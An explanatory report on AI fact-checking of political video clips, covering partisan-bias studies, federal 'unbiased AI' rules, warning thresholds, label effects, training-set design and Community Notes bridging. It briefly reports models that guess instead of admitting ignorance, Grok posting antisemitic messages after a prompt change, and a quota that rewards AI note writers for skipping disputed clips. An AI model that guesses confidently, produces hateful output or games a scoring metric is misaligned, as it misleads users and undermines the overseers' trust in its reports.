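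The study shows that neutral rules against misinformation could have produced unequal suspensions, but it does not show that Twitter's rules were neutral. The researchers did not know why Twitter suspended each account. The period they studied included the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, so some suspensions may have had little to do with news links. They also rated whole websites rather than individual posts, and a trustworthy site can publish a misleading clip. David Rand, one of the researchers, said the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and received more suspensions.

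*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined individual posts, using English-language community notes written on X between January 2023 and June 2024. The researchers estimated each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed, and used a language model to analyse the poster's posts in unclear cases.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
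|---|---|---|
| Share of the 218,382 proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Share of the 19,569 helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. When the researchers used only one of their two methods based on social connections, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on which they used. The imbalance was greatest for health, where Republicans wrote 81.9% of the posts with helpful notes, and smallest for the economy, where they wrote 63.7%.

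The researchers tested two other explanations. Republicans might simply post more on X, but in a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats posted more, even after Musk bought the platform. Democrats might also dominate the note-writing programme and target their opponents, which could explain the imbalance in proposed notes. Bridging should then have reduced that imbalance, but the share of notes on Republicans' posts rose from 60% among proposed notes to 70% among those rated helpful. Partisan complaints did seem to fail often. Users proposed 1,011 notes on posts from Biden's account, and only 13 were rated helpful.

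This is good evidence that the imbalance is not caused only by bias among professional fact-checkers, the reason Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave for replacing them. It is weaker evidence about how much misleading material each side posts. Bridging works equally well for both parties only if their supporters are equally willing to criticise their own side. If Republican raters accept fair notes on Republican posts more readily than Democratic raters accept fair notes on Democratic posts, Republicans will receive more notes rated helpful even when both sides mislead equally often. The data also cover all kinds of posts, so the imbalance could be larger or smaller for edited footage.

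The imbalance also varies by country, so it isn't inherent to conservative politics. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) found a widening gap between US parties in how often politicians linked to untrustworthy sites. In Germany and the UK, mainstream conservative politicians shared only slightly lower-quality information than their opponents on the left, and the gap was not growing. An AI system that learned from American examples to treat conservative posts as suspicious would therefore apply a poor assumption in other countries, and would also be unfair to honest posts by American conservatives.

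### Who chooses what gets checked

These studies do not rule out the strongest complaint against fact-checkers, which concerns the claims they never examine. Suppose reviewers send all of side A's clips to the classifier but only a random half of side B's. Side B's expected flags fall from 125 to about 62 although the classifier has not changed, and an audit of its verdicts would not reveal the unequal selection.

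*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral? (2023)* examined statements that two major US fact-checking organisations had chosen to check. The false statements were more likely than the true ones to mention leading politicians, especially Democrats and especially in election months. The false statements also tended to favour Republicans, while the true ones tended to favour Democrats. This pattern could arise if there were many false attacks on Democrats, or if fact-checkers looked harder for such attacks. Published fact checks aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations because they leave out the statements that nobody checked.

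Policy partly determines which posts are labelled. Swann notes that Meta's programme did not apply to politicians, so a candidate could post a misleading clip without the label an ordinary user would get. On X, a post cannot receive a helpful note unless someone proposes one. Users also choose which posts to ask Grok or Perplexity to fact-check, and users from both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans.

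Fact-checkers can also apply their standards selectively. The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in Reason's article on the Biden clips, argues that leaving out inconvenient context is normal in politics, and that a definition of misinformation broad enough to include it would "either become useless or be applied in highly selective ways". His argument applies far more to trimmed speeches than to miscaptioned footage. Any honest checker would reject footage of the Porto fire presented as Marseille, but a checker could easily demand more context from a politician they dislike. The two-list test makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

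### Whether platform owners tilt the system the other way

Other critics worry more about the platform owners who are replacing fact-checkers than about the fact-checkers. An owner can decide which model judges posts, what instructions it receives and which posts it labels, often without telling anyone. X has not published the criteria for its "manipulated media" label, and it runs the AI accounts that write many of its community notes.

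US law gives platform owners wide freedom to favour some views over others. In August 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta against Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group whose posts Facebook had labelled or demoted. According to MediaPost's *Court Rules For Meta In Battle With RFK, Jr. Over Anti-Vax Posts*, Judge Eric Miller wrote that the First Amendment lets Meta promote views it likes and decline to promote those it finds distasteful. An owner with the opposite politics would have the same right.

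The available results do not show a large tilt towards Republicans on X. Its community notes corrected Republicans more often after Musk took over, and Renault and colleagues found that Grok, like Perplexity, rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. But a smaller tilt could still exist. If the classifier in the example caught 60% of side A's misleading clips and 80% of side B's, it would flag 160 clips from A and 125 from B, so A would receive more flags even though the classifier favoured it. The notes data also end in June 2024, before X let AI programs write notes, so they cannot show how those programs treat each party.

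### Federal demands for "ideological neutrality"

Politicians have also put pressure on the companies. In a 2024 vice-presidential debate, the Republican candidate, JD Vance, accused large technology companies of "silencing their fellow citizens". Republican-led states have passed laws that restrict moderation.

The federal government now also sets political conditions on the AI models it buys. President Trump signed an order against "woke" AI in July 2025, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implemented it that December. The memo sets two principles for language models, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". According to Government Executive (2025), the first requires models to favour accuracy and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.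 The second bars them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that break them. In a May letter, the Department of Energy (2026) said that the principles must appear in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued its own guidance to purchasing officials in October. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

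Crowell & Moring's legal analysis, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, says that the memo bans no particular model but requires vendors to explain how theirs was built, trained and modified. The memo exempts national security systems and models obtained under free, open-source licences. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must also measure and disclose political bias. The memo applies to government purchases, so it does not set rules for how X or Meta label posts. It could still affect those labels if a company changes a model to win federal contracts and then sells the same model to a platform.

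The truth-seeking principle is a reasonable standard for judging footage. A model that followed it would label the fundraiser clip as not showing why Biden stopped. Neutrality is harder to apply because it could mean equal treatment or equal results. An agency that compared error rates on similar clips from each party would approve the classifier in the example, while one that counted flags would reject it. Counting staff complaints would be no better, because the number depends on the users and their existing beliefs as well as the model's behaviour.

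## What an AI system should say and do once it has judged a clip

The verdict on a clip depends on evidence about the footage, but the decision about whether to remove or penalize the post also depends on how much harm the post could do and the consequences of a mistake. A platform that separates these decisions can change its penalties without changing its account of the facts. Someone who thinks removing the clinic clip was too harsh can then say so without disputing what the mayor said.

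### Why act on accurate material at all

The best evidence that platforms shouldn't ignore clips like the clinic speech and concentrate on outright fakes comes from news stories about Covid vaccines. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely in the first three months of the vaccine rollout. They showed survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured how each one changed people's intention to get vaccinated. From the results, they predicted how persuasive the other headlines were, then combined the predictions with Facebook's count of how many people had seen each link.

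Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were the most persuasive per view, but according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. One headline from a respected news outlet suggested that a doctor had died because of the vaccine, although the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. The headline received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, says that unflagged sceptical stories lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated total of 2.28 percentage points per user, and flagged ones by 0.05 points, a 46-fold difference.

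These figures are predicted changes in people's intention to get vaccinated, not counts of people who went unvaccinated. Not every unflagged story was misleading, since a fair report of a rare death can also put people off. The study is therefore a poor argument for suppressing such stories, but it does support checking popular material even when every word is true, starting with what most people are seeing. A slightly misleading clip with ten million views probably deserves attention before an absurd fake with two hundred.

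### Five possible actions

The mildest action is to answer a question. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with X's chatbot from March to May 2025. The typical reply arrived 2.68 minutes after the request and was displayed only 44 times. A wrong reply will therefore usually do little damage, although screenshots can spread it much further, as happened with the Boston protest.

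A platform can also add context, which shows the correction to everyone who sees the post, or attach a label, which does the same with a fixed phrase. Reducing reach means showing the post to fewer people, and the poster may never find out. Removal takes down both the post and any correction attached to it.

Outside the United States, Meta still bases most of these actions on fact-checkers' ratings. Its *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines the ratings, and its *How fact-checking works* lists the consequences of each. Fact-checkers and Meta would probably treat the three invented clips as follows.

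| Clip | Likely rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Porto fire, "Marseille tonight" | False, because real footage is offered as proof of an unrelated event | A notice and a dramatic cut in reach |
| Pension speech | Altered, because the edit reverses the speaker's meaning | The same |
| Clinic speech | Missing context, unless the speaker is a politician | A notice, or nothing |

The exception in the last row is odd. Meta counts an unaltered excerpt as "missing context" if it distorts the original to imply a false claim, but exempts clips of authentic speech by politicians. If a mayor counts as a politician, the clinic clip is exempt unless its caption is false. The exemption keeps fact-checkers out of disputes over political quotes, but voters may most need the missing context in those cases. A chatbot that only answers questions has no reason to adopt the exemption.

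A "missing context" rating is also harsher than it sounds. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* states that the company generally labels such posts without limiting their distribution. But Meta also stops recommending posts once they have a rating, which it says significantly reduces how many people see them.

Fact-checkers tend to favour adding information. Cazzamatta (2026), in *From moderation to chaos*, interviewed 30 experts and found that fact-checkers put counter-speech first. Cazzamatta also examined 2,053 debunking articles from eight European and Latin American countries and found that about 30% of the false content had disappeared, though it was unclear whether Facebook or the posters had deleted it. AFP (2025), a partner in Meta's programme, told the Oversight Board that users need "more information, not less".

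### The form of the answer

Whatever the platform does with the post, the system should report five findings separately:

1. Whether the footage is real.
2. What someone changed or left out.
3. What the full recording or the original context shows.
4. Whether the claim made with the clip holds.
5. How sure the system is, and on what evidence.

The correction itself should come first, because many people will read nothing else. For the pension speech, a good answer might be:

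> This clip joins parts of two sentences and removes about fifteen minutes of the speech between them. The footage is real, but the claim that the minister praised pension cheats is almost certainly false. In the full recording, the minister says at 2:20 that "people who cheat the pension system cost all of us money" and at 17:20 that "nurses who worked through the winter deserve our thanks". The recording does not show who made the edit or why.

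If the system labeled the clip only "false", viewers wouldn't know what was wrong with it, and some would conclude that the video was AI-generated. Labeling it only "real" would be worse because that would appear to confirm that the minister had thanked pension cheats.

Separate findings also let the system state a different level of confidence for each. If it had only the clip and detected a break in the background sound, it could report the join with some confidence but would have to say that it had not found the missing words.

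### How sure to be before warning people

A system that waits for certainty will miss most misleading clips, and one that warns at the first doubt will smear honest people. The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the clip misleads, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. A warning does harm only if the clip is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Silence does harm only if the clip misleads, so its expected cost is *pM*. A warning is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

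*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

An AI system should be more confident that a clip misleads before removing it than before adding a sentence of context, because a wrongful removal silences someone, while an unnecessary sentence mostly wastes readers' time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding context prevents 6 units of harm if the clip misleads and causes 2 if it is honest. Adding context then does more good than harm, on average, when the probability that the clip misleads is above 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. If removal prevents 8 units and causes 38, the threshold is 38 / (38 + 8), or about 83%.

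Even a threshold of 83% is too low, because the platform could add context instead of doing nothing. Removing the clip rather than adding context prevents only 2 more units of harm and risks 36 more, so the threshold for removal is 36 / (36 + 2), or about 95%. It would be lower if context could not prevent the harm, for instance if the false fire video were making people flee a building in Marseille.

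The calculation also needs a realistic value for *p*. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, a moderator with error rates like Gemini 3.1 Pro's caught 97 misleading posts and flagged 145 honest ones. A post that moderator flags therefore has only a 97 / 242, or 40%, chance of being misleading. That would justify a link to the full recording, but not a warning at the 75% threshold, let alone removal.

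*F* and *M* reflect how a platform weighs an unfair accusation against a successful deception. The footage doesn't determine them, so the platform should publish them and use the same values for every party.

### When to abstain

A chatbot that someone has asked for a verdict can also abstain, but that leaves the person without an answer. Suppose the harm from abstaining is 0.5, from a false alarm 3 and from a miss 1. If *p* is the probability that the clip is misleading, calling it misleading does less expected harm than abstaining when 3(1 − *p*) is below 0.5, which means *p* is above about 83%. Calling it honest does less expected harm than abstaining when *p* is below 50%. Between those values, the system should abstain.

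Many leading models are bad at this. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy or were already public. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published that month, reports how often each model guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly: 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

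If two models each could not correctly answer 40 questions out of 100, one that guessed at Astra's rate would give about 24 wrong answers, and one that guessed at Argon's rate would give one or two. The most accurate model is not always the one that guesses least. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Argon has the lowest rate of guessing. The test covers factual recall, not video, so these figures are only a warning that a model may guess when it can't find an original recording.

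Abstaining is most often right for breaking news, but it also has the greatest downside there. Glauser quotes Cameron Martel, a marketing professor who studies warning labels, as saying that language models have no body of information about what is happening now. Martel suggests that AI systems refer breaking news, and claims they can't easily verify, to human fact-checkers. But people take time to check claims. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the typical helpful community note appeared 21 hours after the post, usually well after users had asked Grok about it.

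A public note on a post reduces sharing much more if it appears early. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts on X in 2023, of which 6,757 received a note. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way but never got one. Notes that appeared within about 12 hours reduced a post's total reposts by 24.9%, compared with 0.1% for notes that took more than 47 hours.

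While it abstains, the system can lose less time by reporting what it has found so far. Its reply about the fire video might be, "I can't confirm that this is Marseille. I found no earlier copy of the video and no local report of a warehouse fire there tonight. Neither fact shows that the caption is false." If a later search settles the matter, the system should correct its reply.

### What developers ask of their models

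The main developers publish general rules on politics and honesty, which a system can apply to clips.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable evidence. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking favours abstaining over guessing, but Astra's 59% suggests that writing down a preference does not ensure that a model acts on it.

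Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should give balanced information and use neutral terms on political questions, and be reticent about its personal opinions on divisive issues. But Claude should state clear evidence plainly, even if some people dislike it. The constitution also counts selective emphasis and misleading implication as deception, even when each statement is true, so it would be unacceptable to answer a question about the pension clip with only "the footage is real."

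In the prompts it published for Grok in 2025, xAI told Grok to seek sources representing all sides and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. In July 2025 xAI also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then removed that instruction from the bot on X within days, after the bot posted antisemitic messages. Because a company can change a prompt quickly, a platform's users may not know which rules produced a given verdict.

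All three sets of rules are compatible with the model answer about the pension clip. They differ more in how they treat sources. xAI's suspicion of the media should be applied carefully here, because broadcasters often hold the full recording, even though their opinions may well be slanted. Footage from local television stations showed that MSNBC's Boston video was genuine.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

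Most experiments find that warnings work. Glauser describes one by Martel with more than 14,000 Americans, in which labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. Even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%. But in *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*, Chan, Yi and colleagues (2025) found no direct effect on belief or sharing when they put "True" and "False" labels on some of the posts they showed to people in the United Kingdom, the United States and Hong Kong.

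Attributing a warning to AI does not necessarily weaken it. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), participants saw eight posts, half of them false, with warnings attributed to other users, the platform, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in the false posts, and the AI warnings reduced it slightly more than the others. However, the experiment did not name a particular chatbot, and Renault and colleagues found that reactions to Grok differed by political party once people knew it was Grok.

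Slaughter and colleagues estimate that a note on X reduced further reposts by 46.1% but further views by only 13.5%. Because most sharing happened before the note arrived, reposts over a post's lifetime fell by only 11.6%. Notes about altered media were among those with the largest effects. But notes that arrived more than 47 hours after a post were associated with faster growth in its views, apparently because they drew attention to a stale post. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes also lead users to post angrier and more disgusted replies.

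There is less evidence comparing "missing context" labels with "false" ones. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) compared stories that AFP's fact-checkers checked over 18 months with similar stories that they proposed at daily meetings but didn't check. Fact checks reduced circulation on Facebook by about 8%, and stories rated "False" accounted for the entire effect. This doesn't prove that people ignore softer wording, because Meta also gave "false" posts prominent labels and used the rating as a signal to reduce their distribution, according to Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. An experiment that changed only the wording of the label on an edited clip would answer the question better.

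A harsher warning does not always work better. Gruzd, Mai and Soares showed 1,500 people false claims about the war in Ukraine on a simulated version of Facebook, some with a footnote warning and some behind a blur. Both warnings reduced engagement, with no significant difference between them. Blurring honest footage by mistake does more damage than adding a footnote to it, so the footnote is safer.

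People could also come to distrust genuine footage. General warnings that a feed contains misinformation can make people doubt true headlines, which is a good reason to attach warnings to particular clips. Specific warnings seem to have the opposite effect. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 18 misleading posts and 18 honest ones. When the misleading posts had expert flags, people rated the unflagged honest posts 5.2 points less misleading on a 100-point scale. When the misleading posts had explanatory notes instead, the change was 3.2 points.

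That helps honest posters, but it makes it more dangerous to miss a misleading clip, because viewers may also assume that an unlabelled clinic clip has been checked and cleared. The experiment could not measure that risk, since every misleading post in it had a flag or a note. No honest post in it was wrongly labelled, so it also does not show how much an undeserved label would hurt honest footage.

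### Whether anyone reads the details

A fair objection to detailed answers is that people scrolling through a feed will not read five findings about a speech. The vaccine study supports this objection, since the headline about the doctor did harm even though the article, one click away, included a caveat. A correction can fail in the same way if its important sentence comes fourth.

Explaining why a post is misleading does not reliably work better than simply flagging it. In Drolsbach and colleagues' experiment, people trusted explanatory notes more than expert flags (0.63 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) and recognised misleading posts slightly better with notes. But flags did more to reassure them about honest posts, and the overall difference in how well people told the two apart was not statistically significant. In *Does Explanation Matter?* (2023), an experiment with Covid headlines,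 people found false headlines slightly more believable when the warning included an explanation than when it did not, although the difference only just reached statistical significance.

Clarity probably matters more than length. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes of two or three sentences were associated with slightly larger drops in reposts than shorter or longer notes. Notes that a ten-year-old could read were associated with a 47.4% drop in further reposts, compared with 38.8% for notes that needed more than a tenth-grade education. The easier notes may have dealt with easier cases, so readability may not explain the difference.

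Drolsbach and colleagues also tested an explicit "misleading" label above the explanation. The label raised people's ratings of misleading posts by another 2 points and, on average, did not reduce their trust in the note. Trump supporters trusted the labelled version slightly more, and Biden supporters slightly less.

The objection justifies putting the details second, but not dropping them. The first two sentences of the model answer fit easily within a community note and correct the false belief by themselves. The rest is for the minister's opponents, who will want to check the recording, and for the next person who has to judge the same clip.

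## Training a model to make these judgements

A company that wants to train its own model to judge clips needs thousands of examples labelled with verdicts. Published fact checks are the obvious source, but only about 0.3% of those that Rothermel and colleagues collected yielded a sound claim. A model trained on 1,000 of these fact checks would see about three honest posts, and it could reach 99.7% accuracy on that data by calling every post misleading.

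### The shortage of honest examples

A short calculation shows how much harm this does. A classifier that gives probabilities in effect combines the evidence in a post with how common misleading posts were in its training data:

odds that a post misleads = strength of the evidence × odds before any evidence

In the fact-check archive, the starting odds that a post misleads are 997 to 3, or about 332 to 1. Suppose a local newspaper has published the same fire video with the same location, and that such a match is 20 times more likely for an honest post than for a misleading one. The model divides 332 by 20 and still puts the chance that the post misleads at 94%. On a feed where one post in ten misleads, the correct figure is about 0.6%.

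Training on equal numbers of honest and misleading posts sets the model's starting odds at 1 to 1, so the developer has to adjust its estimates for the feed where it will be used. If the model gives a post an 80% chance of being misleading, the odds are 4 to 1. On a feed where one post in ten is misleading, the developer should divide those odds by nine, which lowers the chance to 31%.

VERITAS got most of its honest examples by correcting faulty claims. The researchers had models check whether anyone would plausibly share each of the roughly 32,000 corrected versions, and dropped the 23.1% that failed. "This fire did not take place in Marseille" is true, but few people would post it, and a model trained on such sentences could learn to treat stilted wording as a sign of honesty. Rothermel and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model might rely on such clues.

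### Paired examples

A better training set shows the same clip with an honest caption and a misleading one. The fire video appears once as Porto and once as Marseille, so the model can't get the answer from the flames. It could still get it from the captions, as Khatiwada's classifier did from punctuation. Using two clips and two captions closes that route too:

| | "Warehouse fire in Porto" | "Warehouse fire in Marseille" |
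|---|---|---|
| Clip from Porto | Honest | Misleading |
| Clip from Marseille | Misleading | Honest |

Each clip and each caption now appears in one honest pairing and one misleading pairing. To label all four pairings correctly, the model must either connect the caption to the footage or memorise the answers. The test set therefore needs fires that are not in the training set, to rule out memorisation.

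For deceptive edits, each pair of training examples should have the same caption but different cuts. One clip might contain only the mayor's first sentence, while the other also includes the sentence about the new clinic. The training set should also include harmless cuts, such as the same speech with a cough removed. Otherwise the model may learn that the shorter version is always the misleading one.

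The model also needs the full transcript for these examples. A model trained to call the clinic clip misleading without seeing the missing sentence learns to guess. For a third copy of the example, with the transcript withheld, the correct answer should be "not enough information".

### Separate scores and disputed labels

A model trained on a single "misleading" label learns the same thing from the Porto fire video and the clinic speech. Training on separate scores, like the four in VERITAS, shows which part of the model's judgement was wrong. VERITAS doesn't score the truth of the fire video's caption, because the video fails on context. Training should skip that missing score, because filling it in as 0 would teach the model to be uncertain about a claim that nobody had assessed.

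Some labels are disputed. Suppose six of ten checkers call the clinic clip misleading. A developer could train on the majority's answer or on the 60% figure. The usual training penalty for a model that gives probability *p* is:

penalty = −0.6 ln(*p*) − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

This penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* is 0.6. An answer of 0.95 would give a penalty of 1.23. If the developer recorded only the majority's answer, the penalty would be 0.51 for an answer of 0.6 and 0.05 for an answer of 0.95, so training would push the model to be more certain than the checkers were.

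An average score can also hide disagreement. VERITAS averages the scores of four language models, and an average of 0 could mean that all four were unsure or that two were fairly sure in each direction. Rothermel and colleagues discard the cases with the sharpest disagreement, which is reasonable for a benchmark but removes the examples from which a model could learn that a case is contested. Disagreement is only worth keeping in the training data for matters of judgement. If the fire was in Porto but four of ten checkers think it was in Marseille, the training target should still be Porto.

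### Fine-tuning or a written policy

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled examples so that it learns the standard used to assign the labels. A policy-based classifier is a general model that receives the written rule with each post and applies it to that post.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used a written policy to build an AI note writer for X. Their instructions gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, three possible answers: write a note, no note needed, or not enough evidence. They told the model to leave a post alone if it was mostly opinion, commenters had recognised it as a joke, or the evidence supported it, and to choose "no note needed" when unsure.

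The policy gave that answer for 29.0% of posts and found too little evidence for another 6.9%. Human contributors later wrote notes that reached "helpful" status on 7.76% of the first group and 12.22% of the second. It therefore missed some posts that deserved a note. The true number is probably higher, since many good notes never get enough ratings.

The two approaches differ most when the rule changes, as it did when X replaced "likely to result in" widespread confusion with "can result in". A model fine-tuned on the old decisions would keep applying the old threshold until someone relabelled the borderline cases and retrained it. With a policy-based classifier, the platform would edit that phrase in the policy, and the classifier would apply the new rule to the next post.

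That edit could still go wrong, because the model might read "can" so broadly that it flags almost everything, or it might barely change its behaviour. A platform should keep a file of decided cases and rerun them after every edit to see which verdicts have changed.

Fine-tuning on examples can teach a model distinctions that nobody has managed to write down, such as how much trimming a newsroom considers normal. But the model also learns the habits of whoever labelled the examples. A model trained on PolitiFact's verdicts would learn to use "half true" as PolitiFact does, even if the platform didn't want that. Either approach is easier to update if the factual scores are kept separate from the platform's rule.

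There is little direct evidence on whether fine-tuning a model or giving it a detailed prompt works better. X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, uses both approaches. One of its models, CN Grok, is fine-tuned on Community Notes data and gets a short prompt, while the general model Grok 4.20 gets a detailed one. According to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, the system submits CN Grok's note when both models produce an acceptable draft, and sometimes submits the other as well. That suggests its engineers prefer the fine-tuned model, but Miller and colleagues don't report separate results for the two.

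### How bridging scores a note

Community Notes offers a training signal that does not depend on professional fact-checkers. Its contributors rate notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", recorded as 1, 0.5 and 0. In the early pilot, then called Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful. An organised group could exploit this rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) dates the switch to bridging to 28 February 2022.

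Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the overall average, which reflects how readily raters call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- *i*ₙ is the note's intercept, meaning the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint do not explain.
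- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software finds the values that best reproduce the actual ratings. It is not given raters' political leanings, so it infers their viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom. It then uses *i*ₙ to determine whether the public sees the note.

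Suppose two people write notes under the clinic clip. Note A reads, "The mayor's enemies are lying again. A new clinic is opening." Note B reads, "The clip leaves out the next sentence, which says the clinic will close only after its replacement opens." Each note gets 20 ratings. Let μ be 0.2, let every rater be equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and let *f*ᵤ be +1 for the mayor's supporters and −1 for opponents.

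| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who rated it helpful | 16 of 16 | 7 of 10 |
| Opponents who rated it helpful | 0 of 4 | 7 of 10 |
| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 80% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's intercept, *i*ₙ | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Note A wins the raw vote, but its intercept is only 0.3. The formula has to predict 1 for supporters and 0 for opponents, so it adds or subtracts 0.5 for viewpoint, giving 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. For Note B, both sides average 0.7, so viewpoint makes no difference and the intercept is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. X's public guide has long given 0.40 as the basic threshold for a helpful note, so only Note B passes.

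The current system has further conditions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that a note's viewpoint must be between -0.5 and 0.5, which would also exclude Note A. Extra models for particular topics and groups of users also affect the outcome. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum at ten ratings for a note to appear publicly and five for raters to reject it.

The formula also penalises large values, so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. In the settings that Andreou and Sirivianos took from X's open-source code, the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints. Suppose only ten supporters had rated Note A, all favourably. The model could attribute their approval to the note's helpfulness or to its viewpoint, and the penalty is smaller for viewpoint. With the other values unchanged, the intercept would be only about 0.13. A note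 therefore can't score well by attracting raters from one side alone.

### Li and Bakker's field test

Li and Bakker's note writer ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. GPT-5-mini saw images directly but only thumbnails of videos, so it relied on Grok to describe the videos. The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 814 of the posts had notes from both. The researchers compared the two sets of notes using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, whom they grouped by the viewpoint the bridging model had assigned them.

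| Raters | AI notes: average share rated helpful | Human notes: average share rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, although the gap was only about half as large among raters on the right. The AI notes also did better for every media type. On the scale from 0 to 1, their estimated advantage among raters in the political centre was 0.127 for text-only posts, 0.108 for posts with images and 0.086 for posts with videos. These estimates are too uncertain to show that video was harder. The video estimate also covers any post with a video, including those where the dispute was about something else. The AI writer had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

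Yet only 13.1% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Timing explains much of this gap. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical AI note got 22 ratings, while the typical human note got 51. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the success rates were almost equal, at 27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human notes.

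The advantage also shrank when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave the two notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. The AI system's notes therefore seem at least as acceptable as the volunteers' notes, but the larger gaps in the table probably overstate how much better they were.

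On posts with both AI and human notes, raters called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The system often took jokes and opinions literally, despite instructions to leave them alone.

### X's interface and the Community Writer

The paper by Miller and colleagues describes the interface that lets outsiders run AI note writers. A new writer must first submit 50 test notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a check for abuse, and enough must score well on a small model that predicts whether raters will find a note relevant and free of opinion.

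After that, a writer's daily quota depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Tying the quota to the hit rate protects volunteers from too many bad drafts, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid disputed clips. Suppose a note on the Porto fire has a 30% chance of a helpful rating and a 2% chance of an unhelpful one, while a note on the clinic speech has a 10% chance of each. The fire note adds an expected 0.28 to the hit rate's numerator and the clinic note adds zero, so a developer who wanted a larger quota would skip the clinic speech.

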